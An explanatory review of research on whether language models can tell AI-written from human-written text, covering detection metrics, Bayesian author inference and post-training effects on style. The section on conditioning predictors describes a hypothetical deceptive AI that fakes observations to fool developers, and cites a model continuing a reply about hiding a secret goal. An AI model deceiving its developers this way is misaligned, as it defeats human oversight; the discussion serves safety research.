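# Whether language models can tell AI-written text from human-written text

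## What it means for a language model to tell who wrote a text

A language model is a computer program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and ever since their prose became fluent, researchers have looked for ways to tell it apart from human writing. One possible way is to use a language model itself. *A Survey of AI-generated Text Forensic Systems* (Kumarage, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) described early tests in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT in 2023, were unreliable when researchers simply asked them whether a human or an AI had written a text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that by November 2026 the leading chatbot models matched Pangram, a detector trained on texts labeled as human or AI.

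A model might also distinguish the two kinds of text in ways other than answering a question. Its internal computations can encode the difference even when its answers don't reflect it, and its predictions can change depending on who wrote a text even if nobody asks about authorship.

### How a language model produces text

The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) reports that vocabularies usually hold between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens. The model uses the text to compute a raw score ℓ for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of token i is exp(ℓᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(ℓ) over the whole vocabulary. During training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that actually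 comes next gets more probability.

A model with only this training is a base model. It has no particular role to play. Given the opening of a news story or half a recipe, it writes the rest. Such a model can naturally be seen as a predictor of what would come next in its data.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant-tuned model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues. In preference optimization, it learns to favor the better of two candidate answers. Reinforcement learning rewards it for answers that score well, for instance by solving a math problem correctly. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) point out that a base model in training only predicts text that already exists, so its output has no effect on what it reads next, whereas an assistant-tuned model in use continually reads its own sentences.

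A language model writes by picking one token, appending it to the text and repeating. It can always take the most probable token (greedy sampling), draw at random with a "temperature" setting that makes unlikely tokens rarer or more common, or draw only from the top few candidates. These settings affect the statistics of the text. Greedy text, for example, contains only the model's first choices, so it is extremely predictable to that model. Findings about "AI text" therefore always depend partly on how the text was sampled.

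Entropy measures how spread out a model's probabilities for the next token are. The formula is H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one token has a probability of 1, 0.69 nats when two tokens are equally likely, and 2.3 nats when ten are.

### Four things "can tell" may mean

In the most familiar sense, a language model can tell who wrote a text if it answers correctly when asked. To test this, researchers put a text into a prompt, ask whether a human or an AI wrote it, and compare the answer with the known author type. The test is zero-shot if the prompt contains no labeled examples and the model has had no training for the task. Desai and colleagues tested 72 models this way, giving each the same prompt, one document at a time and no web access. This test matters most to anyone who wants a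 working detector. It reveals less about the model's internal processing, because a wrong answer could mean either that the model lacked the information or that it had the information and misused it.

A model's token probabilities may also differ between the two kinds of text. AI-written text tends to consist of words to which a language model assigns high probability, with fewer unlikely words than human-written text. To test for this, researchers run a text through a model, record the probability of each token, and use a separate program to classify the text, so even a model that cannot answer questions can be used. Kumarage and colleagues classify both this method and direct questioning as zero-shot detection, which is reasonable for a survey of detectors but hides how different the two abilities are.

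The difference may also lie in the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for every token. Researchers usually look for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, recorded the activations of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, at the last token of each text. They compressed the 4,096 numbers per layer to 100, fitted a probe to texts with known authors, and scored new texts by how far they lay along the direction the probe had found. Fewer than 100 examples brought the probe close to its best performance. But the probe, not the model, learns to separate the texts, using labels the researchers supply. As Laubrock (2026) stresses in *Represented but misread*, a successful probe shows that someone can decode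 the information but does not show whether the model uses it.

Finally, the model's own continuation may depend on who wrote the text so far. To test this, researchers compare the model's predictions after two contexts that are as alike as possible except for their author. They also use steering, in which they add a vector to the model's activations and check whether the output changes. Asvin G. and Lindsey had five assistant-tuned models answer the same 20 prompts, then measured each model's entropy as it read all the answers. Every model was most confident on its on-policy text, meaning text sampled from that same model. This is evidence about self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from all other text, but it doesn't settle whether the model treats human and AI text differently in general. An author-type variable would be an internal state that both tracks whether a human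 or an AI is writing and affects what the model predicts. An accurate probe or a correct answer from the model isn't enough to show that such a variable exists.

A model can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. Laubrock tested six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, along with their assistant-tuned versions, on German texts. Probes separated human from AI texts well in every model, but many of the models' answers were close to guessing, and some ranked the texts the wrong way round. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that assistant-tuned models could report that someone had inserted foreign text into their reply, but through a different mechanism from the one behind the change in entropy. A model could also, in principle, answer correctly because its training data described chatbots' habits at length, yet continue a human essay and a machine essay in the same way.

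### Measuring how well a judge separates the two

In most tests, a judge gives each text a score and calls the text AI-written if the score reaches some threshold. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) sets out this procedure formally. Suppose there are 100 human and 100 AI texts, and the judge flags 80 of the AI texts and 10 of the human ones. It classifies 80 + 90 = 170 of the 200 texts correctly, an accuracy of 85%. Its false-positive rate, the share of human texts it wrongly calls AI-written, is 10%.

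Unlike both of these numbers, AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the proportion of pairs, each made of one AI text and one human text, in which the AI text has the higher score. If that happens in 9,330 of the 10,000 possible pairs, the AUC is 0.933; random guessing gives 0.5. Sensitivity, or d', expresses this separation as a distance. Laubrock computes it as √2 × z(AUC), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For 0.933 that position is 1.5, so d' is about 2.1. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the two averages are about 2.1 standard deviations apart.

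Now compare this judge with one that answers "human" every time.

| | Judge in the example | Always "human" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 100 human and 100 AI texts | 85% | 50% |
| Accuracy where nine texts in ten are human | 89% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 0% |
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.5 |
| d' | 2.1 | 0 |

If nine in ten texts are human-written, a judge that labels every text human without reading it is 90% accurate, which is better than the judge in the example. Its false-positive rate is also zero, so a false-positive rate means little unless it appears with the share of AI texts caught. Among 900 human and 100 AI texts, the judge in the example would flag 90 human texts and 80 AI texts, so most of its flags would be wrong. A small test cannot establish a low false-positive rate, because zero errors on 100 human texts is compatible with a true rate of 2 or 3%. Desai and colleagues used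 9,687 human texts to measure this rate.

An AUC below 0.5 makes d' negative, which means the model tended to score human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Laubrock reports a d' of −0.81 for the assistant-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on short chat messages. A bias towards answering "human" cannot produce a negative d', because it shifts the scores of all texts equally and leaves their order unchanged. Accuracy would not have shown this reversal. In 23 of 36 conditions the models gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so Laubrock scored the gap between the log probabilities of the two possible answers instead of the answers.

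### Texts with more than one author

Telling who wrote a text requires a correct label for it, and a growing share of writing hardly has one. One person drafts an essay and has a chatbot fix the grammar. Another has a chatbot reword the whole essay, keeping the writer's claims but replacing the sentences. Desai and colleagues deal with part of the problem by judging a text's ideas and its prose separately, but the prose is still hard to label. They count any human text as AI prose once it has passed through a language model, and in one of their source datasets the lightest edit changes a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. Because the two definitions conflict, the team did not score Pangram on human texts with AI edits, which make up almost a quarter of the 36,427 documents.

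Adding classes beyond "human" and "AI" helps a little. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, list several systems that add a third class for edited or mixed text, and one with four classes based on who created the text and who edited it. They propose instead to estimate, for each word, whether an AI changed it and how much. The overall amount of editing is S = Q × M, where Q is the share of words affected and M is the average strength of the change. A light polish of 40% of the words at strength 0.2 and a heavy rewrite of 10% at strength 0.8 both score 0.08, though a reader would probably not call them the same kind of text. Quaremba and colleagues found that probe scores also rise gradually as the amount of AI editing increases. Any yes-or-no label therefore requires a threshold on a continuous scale, and moving that threshold changes a model's error rate even when the model stays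 the same.

Even "fully human" is an assumption in many datasets. Desai and colleagues excluded 2,002 supposedly human documents from their false-positive test because some may contain machine-translated text. They also found web pages from before 2022 to which someone had later added AI summaries. Laubrock's human chat messages came from students in a lab course, and there is no way to determine whether any of those students used a chatbot.

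### How a test can give the answer away

A judge can also score well for reasons that have nothing to do with authorship. If the human texts in a collection are about local football and the AI texts are about climate policy, a classifier can separate them by topic alone. Laubrock guarded against this by grouping each human original with AI texts on the same subject and keeping each group together, so that no probe was trained on one member of a group and tested on another. Length can mislead in the same way. The AI chat messages differed considerably in length from the students' messages, so Laubrock cut every message to its first 25 words. This removed the length cue but left the judge very little text to work with.

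Formatting can also skew a comparison, and its effect is harder to notice. In one comparison by Asvin G. and Lindsey, the assistant-tuned Llama-3.1-70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages. But only the replies had chat markup, and the genres differed too, so these differences may explain part of the gap. When the researchers compared models' own replies with those of other chatbots, using the same prompts and layout, models of about that size still showed an advantage of 0.1 to 0.4 nats for their own text.

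Many benchmarks are also public, so a model may have been trained on the test texts or even their labels. Laubrock avoided this by using unpublished chat messages and articles from a local paper that apparently never existed in digital form, but the texts are confidential, so nobody else can rerun those tests. Desai and colleagues added 1,000 news articles published after the release of every model they tested. Recent text brings back the labeling problem, however, because nobody can be sure that a news article from late 2026 was written without AI. They had to use Pangram's verdicts as the reference, and agreement between two detectors is weaker evidence than agreement with known authorship.

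Dates in a text can reveal that a human wrote it, and researchers can test directly whether models rely on them. In 9.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's explanations for fully human texts, the argument was that the text was older than language models. Desai and colleagues replaced every year in 190 dated documents with 2026. For three leading models, this changed at most four verdicts on who wrote the prose and at most four on who supplied the ideas, no more than running the same prompt twice. This suggests that those models cited dates in their explanations more than they relied on them for their answers. For the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 29 verdicts on ideas changed to AI.

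### Why the question matters for using predictors

Much of the AI safety interest in whether models can tell who wrote a text comes from the idea of using them to predict what a careful human would write. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes getting useful work out of a powerful predictor by conditioning it, which means giving it a context, such as the start of a careful human researcher's paper, and letting it predict the rest. Hubinger and colleagues worry that the predictor may predict a different author. An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from human players in 1990 and from a computer in 2022. Similarly, a request for exceptionally good research may lead a predictor to predict that the author is an AI, and to write what that AI would write, even if the AI has bad intentions. Whether stating that a human is writing would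 prevent this depends on whether the model infers the type of author from the text itself, and on whether that inference changes what it writes next.

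## Why a text predictor would infer the type of author

Different authors continue the same text differently. After "The committee met on Tuesday and", a town clerk and a chatbot would favor different words, so a program predicts the next word better if it can infer something about who is writing. The theoretical case that language models infer author type starts from this observation, and its core can be stated in a few lines of probability theory.

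### A prediction as an average over authors

Let a stand for the author type, either human or AI. The probability of the next token is then a weighted average over the two types:

p(next | text) = Σₐ p(a | text) × p(next | text, a)

The first factor is the probability that an author of type a wrote the text so far, which statisticians call the posterior. The second is the probability of the token if an author of that type continues. Suppose a word has a 3% chance of coming next if an AI is writing and a 1% chance if a human is. If the text so far makes an AI author 98% likely, the word's predicted probability should be 0.98 × 3% + 0.02 × 1%, or 2.96%. If an AI author is only 31% likely, the predicted probability should be 1.62%.

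An ideal predictor, one whose probabilities match its data exactly, therefore acts as if it held a posterior over author types, though it need not store one. The formula holds for any property of an author, including being born on a Tuesday. People born on Tuesdays presumably write like everyone else, so the second factor is the same either way and the posterior doesn't affect the prediction. Author type affects the prediction only to the extent that humans and AIs continue a text differently. Even then, a giant lookup table of correct probabilities would satisfy the formula without computing either factor.

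The formula also implies that sampling a long continuation from such a predictor, token by token, is equivalent to choosing the author type once, according to the posterior probabilities, and letting an author of that type write the rest. If an AI author is 31% likely, about 31 continuations in 100 will be AI writing throughout, and the others will be human writing throughout.

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain how GPT-3 can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the model continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although nobody trained it on lists of this kind. They proposed that every training document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual order of facts in a short biography, and that a model has to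 infer the concept to continue the document coherently. They proved a version of this for artificial documents generated by hidden Markov models, random processes that move between unobserved states and emit a token at each step. After n examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is exp(n × r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r settles at a negative value, the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially. This requires each example to provide enough evidence about the concept to outweigh the error introduced by joining unrelated examples, which rarely appear together in ordinary documents. Author type would be another hidden property that a whole document shares, though Xie and colleagues did not study it.

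### How the text competes with a label

Bayes' rule describes how the posterior changes with evidence, and it is simplest in odds:

odds(AI | text) = odds(AI) × p(text | AI) / p(text | human)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Its logarithm is a sum over tokens, so small differences add up. Suppose, for illustration, that one text in ten is AI-written, so the prior odds are 1:9, and that each token of an AI text is on average 0.02 nats (about 2%) more probable for an AI author than for a human one. A reader wouldn't notice a difference that small, but over 300 tokens it adds up to 6 nats, a likelihood ratio of about 403. The odds become 403:9, which is a probability of about 98% that the text is AI-written.

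If the text also has a label saying that a human wrote it, and human texts have this label 100 times as often as AI texts do, the label divides the odds of an AI author by 100. The probability then falls to 31%.

| Tokens of AI text | Evidence from the text | AI probability, no label | AI probability, "written by a human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 nats | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 2 nats | 45% | 0.8% |
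| 300 | 6 nats | 98% | 31% |
| 340 | 6.8 nats | 99% | 50% |
| 600 | 12 nats | over 99.9% | 99% |

A label gives evidence about the author only once, while the text adds more as it continues. If a label changes the odds by a factor of 100, or 4.6 nats, then 230 tokens of contrary text cancel it out at 0.02 nats per token. It would take 460 tokens to cancel out a label that changed the odds by a factor of 10,000.

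In practice the evidence probably accumulates more slowly, because much of it is repeated. After ten uses of a pet phrase, the eleventh adds little. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured something similar in the assistant-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. They showed it up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered like, for instance, a narcissist, and recorded how likely it was to give the next answer in character. A prior plus an evidence term fitted its behavior with a correlation of 0.98 on held-out data, but the evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples. If the 6 nats of evidence above grew with the square root of the text's length, the text would start to outweigh the label at about token 385, and at 600 tokens an AI author would be 84% likely.

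The label's factor of 100 is the least certain of these numbers. Before chatbots, hardly any writer announced being human, because nobody doubted it. Suppose the announcement appears on one human text in 100,000 and on one AI text in 10,000, because content farms add it. Then the label raises the odds of an AI author tenfold. Hubinger and colleagues argue more generally that developers can condition a predictor only on observations, never directly on facts. Somebody could have faked even a web address or timestamp attached to the training data.

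A model may also give a plain statement less weight than it deserves. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) told models how often a coin lands on heads, then asked for the next flip. Base models gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80% whatever they were told, and assistant-tuned versions did only somewhat better. Including three example flips in the prompt improved the predictions considerably. These were mostly small models from 2023 and 2024, and predicting a coin flip is different from inferring an author, but the result suggests that a sentence about the author may not work like the label in the table.

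### Why the inferred author might be an AI

Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model's training data to the output of a camera. The data contains only the text that somebody collected from the internet, so the model has to infer the hidden parts of the world that produced this text, such as the author and the date of writing.

Their evidence that a real model infers an AI author is a single sample. They had text-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model from OpenAI, write a short article under the title "The future of AI" with greedy sampling. At the end they added "This article was written by", and the model completed the sentence with "an AI writer". When the same words came directly after the title, before any article, the model completed them with "[Sophia]". The difference suggests that the article raised the probability of an AI author. But they also offer another explanation, that ending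 an article with such a line may be typical of AI authors.

The sample is weak evidence, for several reasons, some of which the researchers give themselves. The model was instruction-tuned, so its training may have pushed it toward describing itself as an AI. The researchers also got different outputs when they repeated the experiment some time later. "Sophia" is both a common first name and the name of a well-known humanoid robot. Ending an article about AI by revealing that an AI wrote it was also already a familiar journalistic device. Separating these explanations would require testing a base model on human-written articles about AI and AI-written articles about an unrelated subject such as gardening, and recording the probability of "an AI" in each case.

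Greedy sampling is a further problem because it always picks the most probable word, and people don't write that way. An ideal predictor that had seen some greedy text would therefore be right to attribute the article to a machine. It might still mistake text sampled in the ordinary way for human writing.

The rest of the argument doesn't depend on this sample. As AI text spreads on the internet, the prior odds of an AI author rise for every document. Skill is also evidence, as in the chess example of Hubinger and colleagues, and enters the formula as another likelihood ratio. If one human researcher in 10,000 could write a certain paper, while an AI would succeed half the time, that ratio is 5,000. With the earlier 1:9 prior and "written by a human" label, the probability of an AI author is about 85%. This estimate uses no evidence from style, so making AI prose sound more human would not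 change it.

The predictor also doesn't need examples of superhuman AI in its training data. It only needs to have learned that such systems could exist and what they might do, which people have written about at length.

### A limit on what conditioning can achieve

To make a predictor less likely to infer an AI author, a prompt can describe a world in which nobody has built powerful AI. Hubinger and colleagues consider prompts implying that a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, or that a nuclear war has set civilization back while some safety researchers survived and kept working. A good predictor should then assign a lower probability to anyone building a new AI. But these prompts don't rule out an AI that already exists and can fake any observation, including reports of the disaster.

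Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to such an AI existing and 1 in 100,000 to human researchers producing a full solution to AI alignment within a year. (Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend.) If the AI would certainly fake this solution, then seeing a solution makes the odds about 100:1 that the AI wrote it. Adding a nuclear war makes the human explanation even less likely without affecting the AI explanation. No prompt can push the probability of the AI below the initial 1 in 1,000, because every observation is at least as likely under the AI explanation as under the human one.

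The argument is valid, but it makes the very strong assumption that the AI knows what developers will put in their prompts and wants to deceive them. Hubinger and colleagues note that the floor drops if the AI is less certain to fake the observation, and that at a 1% chance of faking it, the odds in the example are about even. Ordinary chatbot text has no such floor because chatbots don't coordinate to put human bylines on everything they write, so a byline that AI texts rarely carry can lower the odds as far as its likelihood ratio allows. Training only on older text would move the floor back to what an observer at that time should have assumed about existing AIs, but it would exclude much of the training data.

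### How closely real models follow Bayes' rule

All of this describes an ideal predictor. Xie and colleagues assumed a model that fits its training distribution exactly, and they tested their theory on a small artificial dataset. Models trained on that dataset learned from examples in the prompt, and the hidden concepts in the data were crucial to this. But larger models learned better from examples than smaller ones with the same training loss, so predicting the training data equally well does not guarantee equally good inference. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the result is not a theorem about arbitrary natural-language prompts.

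A more general theorem covers any model for which the order of observations makes no difference to their joint probability. The model's predictions are then mathematically equivalent to Bayesian inference about some hidden variable, even if nobody trained it with such a variable. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses this theorem to study when a language model has an implicit hidden variable. The theorem applies to a series of coin flips or patients in a drug trial, but not directly to an essay, because the order of the words matters.

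Even where order should not matter, models from a few years ago deviated from Bayesian behavior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, had models fill in missing observations with their own guesses before making a prediction. On average, this should not change the prediction, because the guesses add no information about the world. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 passed this test on short sequences in some settings, but their predictions drifted over longer ones.

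If an ideal predictor samples a continuation from its own probabilities, its posterior probability that the author is an AI rises in some samples and falls in others, but stays the same on average. A model without this property could begin by writing like a human and gradually drift towards predicting an AI author as its own imperfect sentences accumulate. How often that happens depends partly on whether models can spot machine writing more easily than they can avoid producing it. Falck and colleagues showed that drift can occur with simple synthetic data, but their results leave open whether it would favor an AI author.

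Newer models still misjudge the strength of evidence. In the coin test of *BayesBench* (2026), models usually moved their predictions in the right direction as they saw more flips, but smaller ones often stayed too close to 50% and larger ones frequently became too confident. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models invented classes of proteins, the prior probability of each class and the exact statistics of every experiment, then asked for updated probabilities. None of the five models they tested updated accurately without reasoning (working through the problem in text before answering). With reasoning, recent open models came close to the exact answer, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as a program that applied Bayes' rule perfectly.

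The improvement from reasoning matters mainly when someone asks a model who wrote a text. A base model continuing an essay cannot reason between words, so its situation resembles the condition in which the models did badly. At most, we can expect its predictions to shift in the right direction. The 98% and 31% in the example are not forecasts for any actual model.

### One hidden variable or many cues

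Some AI safety researchers describe base models as simulators, which imitate whatever kind of person or process would have produced the text. On this view, a model would naturally represent "an AI wrote this." Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, list real and fictional AI systems among the characters a model learns to imitate before post-training. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4 had to continue a reply that began with a warning to itself not to reveal its secret goal, and it wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. Since this is a stock motive in stories about AI takeover, they think the model was drawing on fictional AIs.

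But an AI character differs from an AI author. A human novelist wrote the lines of the computer HAL 9000, and a chatbot may have written a blog post in the voice of a mother of three. A model could represent in detail how fictional robots talk without representing which texts a machine wrote. The "AI writer" of the GPT-3.5 sample might be such a fictional character.

*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, an online essay, argues that a model's state corresponds to a distribution over many processes that could have generated the text, involving many different agents, and not to one particular agent. This fits the averaging formula better than the picture of an actor in a role does, and it suggests how a model could lack a separate variable for author type. A model might distinguish "search-optimized travel article from 2024", "undergraduate essay" and thousands of other kinds of document.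 If the kind of document already determines which words are likely, knowing the author type adds nothing. The share of AI authors would differ from kind to kind, so an outside observer could work out a probability of AI authorship from the model's state, but the model would never have to compute it. A statement that a human is writing would then affect the model's predictions by favoring the kinds of document in which such statements occur.

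In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) had the assistant-tuned Llama-3.1-70B answer a question about the night sky as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. The model then reread each answer under a prompt that described it as a helpful assistant. Its average surprise over the first 20 tokens was two to three times as high as under the original role prompt, but the gap had narrowed considerably by token 80. Asvin G. sees this as consistent with a posterior moving from the assistant to the character, but it is also consistent with pirate words simply making more pirate words likely. Because an AI wrote all the answers, the experiment shows that the model adapts to a voice but cannot show that it infers the type of author. In a related test, where the model judged whether it had written a summary, no single direction in its activations correlated with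 its answers at more than about 0.58. Asvin G. concludes that the signal is spread over several overlapping cues.

Training may also do little to make a model represent author type separately. With the numbers from the worked example, a predictor that always assumed 1:9 odds would lose only about 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.0018 nats per token compared with one that knew the author. This is about a thousandth of the 1.74 nats of entropy that Asvin G. and Lindsey measured on web pages. Genre changes the likely words much more, so learning to recognize recipes and contracts improves predictions much more. The benefit of knowing the author type also falls as the share of AI text in the training data falls. If that share is one text in 1,000, the benefit is 0.00002 nats per token, and for a base model whose data ended in 2019, it was almost zero.

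## How assistant-tuned writing differs from human and base-model writing

A model can tell AI text from human text only if the two differ, and how much they differ depends on whether the AI is a base model or an assistant-tuned one. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) compared both kinds of model with human writers. The researchers took 12,000 English texts by people, including academic articles, news, fiction, blogs and film scripts, and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave six models the first passage, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared each result with the second passage. The models were two sizes of Llama 3, each in a base and an assistant-tuned version, plus GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, which are both assistant-tuned. Only 8,290 of the texts were usable because the models sometimes refused or wrote too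 little.

### Grammar

The researchers counted 66 features of vocabulary, grammar and rhetoric from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber. GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "slamming the door" in "she left, slamming the door", 5.3 times as often as the human authors. It used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives) 2.1 times as often and joined phrases with "and" 1.9 times as often. It used agentless passives, such as "the door was slammed", about half as often. The assistant-tuned Llama models also overused the first three features, while the Llama base models stayed close to human rates. Larger models were no closer to human writing than smaller ones.

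Two invented sentences show the difference. A person might write, "The library closed in May, and people were angry because they had nowhere to go when it rained." An assistant-tuned model from 2024 would be more likely to write, "The closure of the library sparked frustration and disappointment, leaving residents without a vital refuge and underscoring the importance of shared spaces." The second sentence has two participial clauses and several abstract nouns, and no person is the subject of a verb.

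The same shift appears when people write essays with a model's help. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that such essays have half as many pronouns and a third more adjectives. Even when asked for minimal edits, models increased the number of adjectives by 40 to 87%.

Reinhart and colleagues also trained classifiers on the 66 features. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, identified which of seven sources (a human or one of the six models) wrote a text with 66% accuracy, against 14% for guessing. Most of its errors confused two sizes of the same model. It labeled 4.2% of the AI texts human and 9.8% of the human texts AI. Random forests that only had to separate human text from a single model's text typically reached 93 to 98% accuracy.

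A simpler classifier that only adds up weighted features did about as well as random forests on assistant-tuned models, but reached only about 75% on the Llama base models. Random forests also did worse on base models than on assistants, but they beat the simpler classifier because they can use combinations of features. Base-model text is therefore still distinguishable from human text. Each feature occurs at roughly the human rate, but the features combine slightly differently than in human writing.

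### Words and formatting

Differences in vocabulary are even larger. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human authors and "tapestry" 155 times as often, and 23% of its texts contained "tapestry". Neither word would be strange in a novel, but GPT-4o also used such words in genres where people rarely do. The base models' texts showed no comparable pattern. Llama 3 8B overused "Deborah" the most, largely because one text repeated the name 308 times.

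Some habits belong to one model. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 replies from each of five chatbots of 2024 and trained a classifier to name the chatbot. It was right for 97.1% of new replies, against 20% for guessing. The researchers then removed parts of the text and retrained the classifier to see which parts mattered:

| What remained of the replies | Accuracy, five chatbots | Accuracy, four base models |
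|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| Words in random order, no punctuation or formatting | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Formatting only, such as headings, lists and bold type | 73.1% | 38.5% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% | 71.7% |
| A one-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1% | 44.7% |

Formatting does little to identify which of the four base models wrote a text, a task where guessing is right 25% of the time. Word choice alone identifies a chatbot most of the time, but the high accuracy on paraphrased text suggests that chatbots also differ in what they include.

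Post-training seems to change a model's writing a great deal. Sun and colleagues could tell the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B from its assistant-tuned version with 96.8% accuracy, but could tell Alibaba's base model from Meta's with only 81.7%. Part of this contrast may come from the prompts, because the base models continued web pages while the assistants answered chat questions.

### Where the overused words come from

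Researchers first noticed the overused words in scientific abstracts. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million abstracts from the biomedical database PubMed for words whose use rose sharply between 2020 and 2024. They excluded words whose rise had an obvious reason, such as "omicron", and kept the 21 that GPT-3.5 also overused when it wrote abstracts, including "delves" and "underscores". These words were far rarer in Wikipedia, news and older abstracts than in GPT-3.5's output, so the model was probably not just copying its training data. Juzek and Ward also found no variety of English in which the words were especially common, though their samples for most varieties had only about a million words. This counts against the popular theory that "delve" came from the English of African workers who rate chatbot answers.

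Post-training was the most likely remaining cause. A follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), compared how the base and assistant-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continued the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the base model's text to 51.4 in the assistant's, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. The assistant used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and all but one of them more often than the human authors did in the real second halves. A few of the 814, such as "radar", are accidents of the sample.

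Juzek and Ward then tested whether human raters favor these words. Participants from countries like those where AI companies often hire raters read pairs of abstracts that differed mainly in how many of the overused words they contained. The participants chose the abstract with more overused words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent. A second analysis allows for differences between raters and between abstracts, and its results imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%. The tiny p-value reported for this analysis comes from comparing the preference with zero instead of 50%.

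Even if the preference is real, it may be too weak to explain the overuse. In the idealized form of preference optimization, a model's new probability for an answer is proportional to

p(answer) × exp(r / β)

Here p is the probability before this stage, r is the reward implied by the raters' choices, and β controls how far the model can move from where it started. A 52.4% preference implies a difference in r of ln(0.524 / 0.476), or about 0.1. With β = 0.1, a common setting, this stage multiplies the favored abstract's probability relative to the other's by about 2.6. That is a large effect for such a slight preference, but it is much smaller than the increase in "nuanced", which became more than 80 times as frequent. In pairs where the word-heavy abstract contained "nuanced", raters chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time.

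Supervised fine-tuning could also cause the overuse. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of the Qwen base model on replies by Llama and another on replies by Google's Gemma. A classifier could then tell the two copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. Since developers commonly train on text from other models, the words one chatbot overuses can pass to later models without any rater choosing them. There is good evidence that post-training causes the overuse, but much weaker evidence that preference training in particular does.

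Post-training can also remove a base model's habit. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted em dashes in essays by twelve assistant-tuned models. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per 1,000 words. Meta's assistants used none, although the Llama 3.1 8B base model used about 0.5. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2 but ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so the number of em dashes in a single text is not strong evidence of whether a human or a model wrote it.

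### How post-training narrows a model's writing

A base model spreads its probability over the many ways people might continue a text, and post-training concentrates it on fewer of them. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked this in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers release a version after each stage. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Supervised fine-tuning removed 38% of the base model's variety, preference optimization another 23% and reinforcement learning 5%, leaving about a third.

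The training data mattered more than the procedure. A version of Olmo 3 that learned from the written reasoning of only two other models lost 62% of its variety in supervised fine-tuning alone. When reinforcement learning was the only post-training, the loss was 7%. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) also found that most of the similarity between a model's answers was present after supervised fine-tuning. The paper leaves open whether this stage creates the similarity or only reveals a tendency the base model already had.

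The evidence on wording is less consistent. After post-training, Olmo 3's stories varied less in meaning (down from 0.54 to 0.20) but more in phrasing (up from 0.23 to 0.80). But *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that newer assistant-tuned models vary their words and grammar less than older ones, while human news writing hardly changed. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) also found that language models use a smaller range of words and phrases than people do.

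These findings probably conflict less than they seem to, because the comparisons differ. Karouzos and colleagues compared Olmo 3 with its base model, while the other two works used human writing as the standard. Karouzos and colleagues also sampled the base model at a temperature of 0.6 instead of the recommended 1.0. Base models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures, which would make their phrasing look poor.

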